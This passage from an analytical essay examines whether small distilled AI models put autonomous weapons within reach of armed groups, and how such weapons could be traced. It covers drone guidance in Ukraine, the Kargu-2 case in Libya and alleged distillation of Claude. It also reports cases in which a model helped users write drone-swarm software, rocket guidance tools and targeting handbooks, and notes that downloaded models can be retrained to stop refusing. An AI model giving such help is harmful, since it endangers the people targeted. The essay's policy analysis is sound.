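3. Software was the main obstacle that kept autonomous weapons from most armed groups.
4. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the *weights*, the learned parameters that anyone can then download and run.

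If all four claims are true, every capable small model a developer releases makes these weapons permanently easier to build, but some of the claims are stronger than others.

### How well small models guide drones

The easiest job for a small model is to follow a vehicle that an operator has already marked. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that such software raised the share of drones that reached their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% reduces the average number of drones an army needs for each hit from about seven to 1.3.

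Those figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published three months later, is much less positive, finding that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale. Combat footage showed a Russian munition locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. CSIS gave an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, while a Ukrainian manufacturer told the institute's sources that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both armies were meanwhile expanding their use of drones that trail an optical fibre. Jamming doesn't affect these drones, so a human can fly them all the way to the target.

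Machine guidance has spread since then. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it had been unworkable on Ukraine's small, cheap drones only 13 months earlier. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise the share of its purchased drones that had AI guidance from 0.5% to 50% within the year. According to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, soldiers used partly autonomous drones daily in 2025, but drones flown entirely by people were still far more numerous and caused most of the casualties. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though this doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets.

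Models that process both images and text have become smaller too, and in 2025 developers released some with fewer than a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. A user can describe an object to such a model in ordinary words rather than choose from a fixed set of labels. But a model that describes a clear photograph well may fail on a blurred picture from a moving drone, and there is little public evidence about how these models perform in combat.

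The hardest task is still working out whether a person is a lawful target, and no small model is known to do it reliably. Small models therefore become good enough for an attacker who is content to kill anyone in a crowd before they become good enough for an army that wants to obey the law.

### Drones that never needed a teacher

The claim that distillation made all this possible is the weakest of the four. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images and adapt existing open-source vision software. The defence ministry's own team found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than one comprehensive model. This approach does not require a large teacher model, and the radar-seeking munitions of earlier decades had no learned model.

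Some of the open-source software may contain distilled models, since developers don't always publish how they trained them. Still, a classifier with a few dozen labels doesn't need to learn from a model as large as a chatbot. If every developer of large models had prevented distillation from the start, machine-guided drones would probably have appeared in Ukraine at about the same time.

Large models could still help the people who build such weapons, starting with labelling images. CSIS describes this as slow work for which the Ukrainian ministry lacked staff, so the ministry relied on volunteers and private companies. A large model that accepts images could save time by proposing labels for people to correct, but it may mislabel unusual or camouflaged objects, and people still have to collect the images.

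Help with engineering probably matters more. A language model that writes and corrects code can make a mediocre programmer more productive, and a small open-weight model can do this without a company monitoring its use. Planning is a third possibility, although the war games described earlier suggest that a group would be unwise to rely on a model's plans. In all three cases, the distilled model would run on somebody's computer, not in the drone. Its help to people who have the motive but lack the skill is therefore a more plausible worry than a chatbot inside a weapon.

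### The reported distillation of Claude

On 23 February 2026, four days before its contract dispute with the Pentagon peaked, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other firms.

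None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to object to cheaper rivals, and it used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models, and Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit extraction and standard industry practice is blurred.

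The part of the allegation most relevant to weapons is Anthropic's argument that students made in this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A student learns to reproduce the answers it trains on, but training doesn't copy the monitoring around the teacher. Anthropic also argues that foreign governments could put these students into military systems, and that the risk would multiply if the developers released the weights. A supplier's refusal to power autonomous weapons, such as Anthropic's, would then restrict its customers but not anyone who used the student.

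The campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, although Moonshot's also covered computer vision. If the allegations are true, the student models would be more useful for writing software and making plans than for recognising vehicles from the air. Anthropic presented no evidence that anyone had used them in a weapon.

### How long a lead lasts

Nobody can recall released weights. A developer can delete its own copy and forbid certain uses in a licence, but it can't reach the copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests.

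Refusing to release a model delays others but doesn't stop them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones that year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the most capable open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The average rose to six months when they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than that of the model it was catching up with. In October 2025, they had found an average of three months.

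The true delay may be longer, as the researchers acknowledge, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best models. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate software. The delay also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

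The best open-weight models are often too large for a home computer, so these figures don't show what fits on a small device. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. For example, in Epoch's later scores, a 35-billion-parameter Chinese model released in February 2026 got 144.9 and Anthropic's leading model from a year earlier got 142.0, a difference within the margin of error. At 4 bits per parameter, the Chinese model would need 17.5 GB, which a powerful home computer can hold but most phones can't.

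These scores mostly reflect mathematics, coding and general reasoning. They support the worry about engineering help far better than the one about drones, because the perception models that drones use have been freely available for years. Withholding a new language model cannot now prevent any danger that comes from releasing those perception models.

### What still stands in the way

An armed group that wanted an autonomous weapon would need an airframe and explosives as well as a model. Airframes are easy to get, because shops sell drones to anyone. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, count more than 100 modified commercial drones in Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Explosives are harder to get where governments control them, and people who try may attract police attention. American authorities stopped two drone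 plots in 2024, and Australian police arrested seven people in November 2025 in a case that involved an explosive drone.

Testing is also a serious obstacle. A drone that hits a parked car on a clear day may fail in rain or against a moving target, and its makers can only find this out by flying it many times. Ukraine has an army, a drone industry and a war that provides constant tests and images, yet it was still short of computing power and AI specialists in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A clandestine group would have far less of all these resources and would want to keep its test flights hidden.

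AI has reduced the skill needed to use a drone much more than the skill needed to build one. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Paterson and Khalil agree that AI makes drones easier to fly, but write that developing autonomous navigation still takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. A language model can help with the code and perhaps some of the knowledge, but it can't provide testing facilities.

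Software was one obstacle among several, and it may matter most for groups that already have explosives, drones and somewhere to test them. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar, where armed groups use them more than almost anywhere else, to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, informal networks and improvised production. In January 2026, Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the international airport in Niger's capital with nearly a dozen armed drones, according to ADF Magazine. Lawfare reports that JNIM, the region's al-Qaeda affiliate, has carried out drone attacks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo.

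These groups became dangerous using human-piloted drones. Paterson and Khalil list no attack or plot in which a drone was reported to have selected its own target. A group whose enemy can't jam its radio links gains little from autonomy, because a human pilot is cheap and usually better at finding the target. The incentive to use autonomous drones grows as more armies and police forces learn to jam drones.

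If autonomous weapons reach armed groups, they may well arrive ready-made. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes how violent groups were long interested in drones but lacked the means to use them, until Hezbollah and Hamas, which had state support, showed how. A government could supply guidance modules as it supplied drones, or a group could capture some. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software because they expect Russia to examine captured drones, and CSIS says an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks but takes much longer to reproduce the software. This is the best evidence that software is still an obstacle for some people, but a group that receives a working module from a friendly government doesn't need to reproduce it.

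### *Slaughterbots* nine years later

In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film set in the near future in which palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill assigned targets. A salesman boasts that $25 million worth of them can kill half a city, and unknown attackers then use them to murder politicians and student activists.

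Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, replied a month later that armies were already developing ways to stop small drones and that even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. He also thought a ban wouldn't keep terrorists from making crude versions. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction. Russell's main concern was scale, because an attacker could launch as many drones as he could buy, even without enough pilots to fly them.

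The film correctly predicted that small drones would soon carry software able to recognise targets. So far, it has been wrong about how they would be used and by whom. Armies have used machine guidance mainly to hit vehicles and positions that people picked, with drones much larger than a palm. Swarms were still limited to small experiments in early 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War described Russian tests with groups of two to six drones. There is no confirmed case of a massacre by drones that recognised faces.

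The film also didn't show how deadly cheap drones would become while people were still flying them. According to Breaking Defense, these drones had replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in Ukraine by March 2025. Scharre's confidence in defences has proved more justified for military bases than for public places. Paterson and Khalil point out that each anti-drone system protects only a small area and that none stops every kind of drone, so a government can't protect every parade and power station.

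## Whether an autonomous weapon can be traced to its makers

Governments can't guard every possible target, so they have to deter some attacks by finding and punishing whoever is responsible. Some people fear that this won't work against autonomous weapons, because they think a drone that carries a freely available model and has no radio link to a pilot can't be traced.

"Untraceable" can mean four things: that nobody can establish whether the weapon selected its own target, who launched it, who built it, or who trained its model. The launcher, builder and trainer may be different parties. For example, an armed group might launch a drone built in a foreign factory and guided by a model that a university trained to count cars. Finding the factory or the university wouldn't identify the group.

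### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute about whether an attack was autonomous concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

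The passage is part of one paragraph in a 548-page report, and the press reported on it more than two months later. Headlines included Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021). The articles were often more cautious than their headlines. Axios, for example, wrote "if confirmed" and said it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died in the attack.

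The panel's wording supports less than the headlines claimed. The panel wrote "or", so it is unclear whether ordinary drones or autonomous weapons hit any given convoy. A weapon that doesn't need a connection to its operator may still have one, and "remotely engaged" describes a human pilot at least as well as a machine. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, notes that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. In a footnote, the panel attributes its account of the fighting to confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published research, its own analysis and social media, but it doesn't indicate which of these supports the claim about programming.

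Experts read the passage differently. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for law students, reproduces an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said we don't know whether it did. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to tell which weapon caused which deaths.

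İsmail Demir, Turkey's head of defence procurement, denied the story. He said that a human controls the drone's flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but conceded that Turkey had the technology to field an autonomous version. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told reporters that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the story, but STM's advertising isn't neutral evidence either. The company had boasted of onboard machine-learning algorithms that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc."

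Kallenborn explained that outsiders couldn't settle the matter because a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Video of the attack would show the same dive and explosion either way. Wreckage may show only what the drone was able to do. To establish whether it selected its own target that day, investigators would need a log from the drone, a recording of its radio traffic or a truthful account from its operator. Usually only the army that launched the drone has access to any of these.

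### Wreckage and paperwork

Investigators usually have more success finding out who built a weapon than who used it. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2, a drone made by STM. It also says nobody knows exactly who deployed the drones. The panel's account places the drones on the Tripoli government's side, but Turkish military advisers were working with that side, so a Libyan or a Turkish crew might have launched any particular drone.

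A weapon's parts can be traced to makers in several countries. In 2022, Russia began striking Ukraine with drones that it called Geran-2. Investigators matched the wreckage to an Iranian design, the Shahed-136, although Iran at first denied supplying any. Many of the electronic parts inside came from American and other Western companies, including chips from companies in countries that were arming Ukraine.

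A part's serial number can help investigators trace a weapon if the manufacturer recorded who bought the part. After the first sale, investigators depend on the records of every reseller, and cheap electronic parts may be resold many times. The commercial Nvidia computer in the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is therefore weak evidence by itself of who built the drone.

Investigators also study how weapons reach a war. The UN panel listed about 100 suspicious flights in early 2020 by a Kazakh airline, mostly from the United Arab Emirates to Libya, in support of Haftar's forces. It combined aircraft registrations and flight-tracking data with satellite images of the planes on the ground. It also compared cargo documents and found that, for one January flight, the air waybill named a charity as the recipient while the cargo manifest named a unit of the Emirati armed forces.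 Kazakhstan suspended the airline's operating certificate that April.

The panel still couldn't identify who had chartered many of the flights, because the airline withheld its contracts and most of its cargo records. Jordan, Turkey and the Emirates either didn't answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. These obstacles had nothing to do with artificial intelligence, and the panel publicly named the states it held responsible despite them.

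### What a provider's records show

Wreckage and shipping papers are unlikely to reveal whether a language model helped plan an attack or write a weapon's software. But if the model runs on its provider's computers, the provider may have a record of every request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that during the war between the United States and Iran, an account that Anthropic links to Iran used Claude to collect public information about American naval forces in the region and turn it into target recommendations. With Claude's help, the user wrote a program that compiled "targeting handbooks", which included the names of American personnel. Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities.

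Mint's *US-Iran war* notes that Anthropic didn't report any use of the material in an attack. The case involved planning, not an autonomous weapon, but it shows what a provider can learn about its users. The account had also developed software for Iranian state systems, which presumably helped Anthropic link it to Iran. Its location would have been a poor guide, because Anthropic doesn't serve Iran and Iranian operators reached its models through servers abroad, according to The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral*. Anthropic didn't name an agency, and outsiders can't check its reasoning because they can't see the records.

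The report also describes a group in Russia that, from mid-May 2026, used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. A small language model on each drone was meant to choose whether to attack, observe or return. It would be able to pick targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human. The group had loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards but had tested the swarm only in simulation, and nobody has shown that this design works in combat.

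Anthropic concluded that the group was a small team of freelancers and not a Russian state body. The group claimed to have state funding, including from the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this even though it had the group's own requests. If one of these drones had later crashed in Ukraine, investigators would have found a small model that wasn't Claude and code with no obvious sign that Claude had helped to write it. Anthropic's records might have been the only evidence that Claude was involved.

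Providers may also learn of a weapon before there is any wreckage. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

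The same limit applies to any model that people run on their own computers, since its developer has no records to search and no account to close. Investigators would have to seize the computer, which might let them identify the model. But knowing the model's name hardly narrows the search if it is an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Hosted models can also be misidentified. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. If so, even an honest user could have named the wrong model. Software found in a wreck can also suggest the wrong supplier. Anthropic says that Russian hackers stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system, so a drone might carry a company's software even though the company never supplied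 it.

### Marks that pass from teacher to student

If investigators recover a working language model, they may want to know whether someone distilled it from a larger one, called the "teacher". Several research groups have developed ways for the teacher's owner to find out. Most rely on a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the teacher's text that readers don't notice.

In the standard scheme, a secret key and the last few words of the text determine which words, for example half the vocabulary, count as "green" at each step. The teacher model is slightly more likely to choose green words. A student model trained on enough of the teacher's text also becomes more likely to choose them, but to a lesser degree. To test a suspect model, the teacher's owner gives it many unfinished texts and measures how often it continues with a green word.

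Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a formula for how strong this evidence is. If a model never learned from the teacher, the probability of a result at least this extreme is no more than

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

γ is the share of all words that are green, g is the share of green words in the suspect model's output, and n is the number of texts. Suppose half of all words are green and the suspect produces 51.5%. With 1,000 texts, p is 0.64, which is no evidence of a mark. With 10,000 texts it is about 0.01, and with 20,000 about 0.0001. The owner can therefore detect a very faint mark if they can query the model often enough.

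A stronger watermark is easier to find but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues eased this trade-off by using another model in place of the unknown student to predict which green words a student would most readily learn to favour. On a set of school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the standard watermark gave a p-value of 0.09 and theirs gave 0.01. The lower value is still not enough on its own to accuse anyone, because an owner who tested 100 unrelated models at that level could expect about one false match.

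Other results suggest that the marks survive distillation. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a student trained on a watermarked teacher's continuations of 40,000 short texts inherited the mark. Students trained on unmarked text triggered false alarms slightly more often than the intended 1%, so the paper advises owners to include such students when setting the match threshold. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a test that needs only the suspected student's answers. It checks whether the student matches the teacher's key more closely than unused decoy keys.

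Watermarking still reduces the quality of a model's writing. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) found that an earlier evaluation had substantially understated the damage to open-ended writing, and that weaker marks did less damage but were harder to detect. It proposes sparser marks, which an owner can detect by combining evidence from many answers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often require the owner to have marked the teacher model in advance. Those methods can't help with text the teacher produced before it was marked.

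These methods suit a company that suspects a rival of copying its model, but they are much less useful to someone examining a crashed drone. A perception model doesn't produce text, so a text watermark can't appear in its output. Even a clear match would identify only the teacher model, whose owner may have done nothing wrong. It wouldn't show who trained the student model or who put it in a weapon. The owner of the secret key would be both the accuser and the main expert witness, so a court would probably want someone independent to repeat the test.

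### States, armed groups and lone attackers

Autonomy does little to hide a state that wants to deny an attack. Few states have both the means and a motive for any given strike, and foreign intelligence services watch them closely. A state can still deny responsibility if its accusers can't publish their evidence without exposing their sources, but that was true long before drones. Autonomy does give a new excuse to a government that can't plausibly deny launching a drone. It can claim that the software chose a school by mistake or, if admitting autonomy would be more embarrassing, that an operator ordered the strike. The Libyan case suggests that outsiders would struggle to disprove either claim.

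Armed groups often claim their attacks because they want people to fear them, so the harder question is usually who supplied the weapon. If a government gave a group finished guidance modules, investigators would probably learn more from the hardware and the route it travelled than from the model, and they already know how to trace both.

The fear that an autonomous weapon can't be traced is most justified for a lone attacker. He may not belong to any organisation that the police can infiltrate, and a drone that flies without a radio link gives them one fewer clue. If he also runs a model on his own computer, no provider will have a record of how he used it. But he still has to get explosives and find somewhere to test the drone, and the police can catch him doing either without knowing which model he uses.

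### What could make tracing easier

Governments could require manufacturers to mark important drone parts and record who bought them. This would help most with parts that few companies make, and less with cameras and small computers, which millions of people buy for harmless reasons. A mark also doesn't show what happened to a part after its first sale.

Transfer controls are meant to keep weapons from reaching the wrong buyer. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia told the Geneva experts on 3 September 2026 that it would have welcomed a passage on responsible transfers of autonomous military technology in the revised text, including the risk that someone diverts the weapons to another user. The chair had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing. Armenia wants future talks to return to the subject.

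Such controls need governments willing to enforce them, and in Libya suppliers have been easier to identify than to stop. In June 2020, a European naval mission tried three times to inspect a cargo ship bound for Libya, and Turkish frigates prevented it each time. The UN panel later found that the ship had broken the embargo by carrying military vehicles, and it called the embargo "totally ineffective". According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the panel's latest findings were that breaches had been continuous up to February 2026, and it named five states, including Turkey and Italy.

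Dual-use goods make enforcement even harder. The panel recorded a shipment of more than 600 ordinary four-wheel-drive vehicles that Haftar's forces could fit with guns, and accepted that the shipping company couldn't reasonably have known this. Anthropic similarly reported that a Russian buyer used Claude to procure military and civilian goods through other countries, and that each request for a price or a supplier looked mundane by itself.

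Model providers could keep records longer and share them with investigators under a court order. This would have helped with the Yemeni and Russian projects, at least until the users moved to models of their own. Providers would also have to store the private questions of millions of people who have nothing to do with weapons, and a government could demand those records to find dissidents. If the rules for hosted models become strict enough, the people investigators most want to find will be the most likely to switch to local models.

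None of these measures would establish whether a weapon selected its own target. Armies would have to fit autonomous weapons with protected logs that record when a person intervened, and let someone independent read them after a disputed strike. The adopted Geneva text has no provision for making the weapons' operation traceable. If the Kargu-2s in Libya kept logs and anyone still has them, those logs could confirm or refute Turkey's denial.
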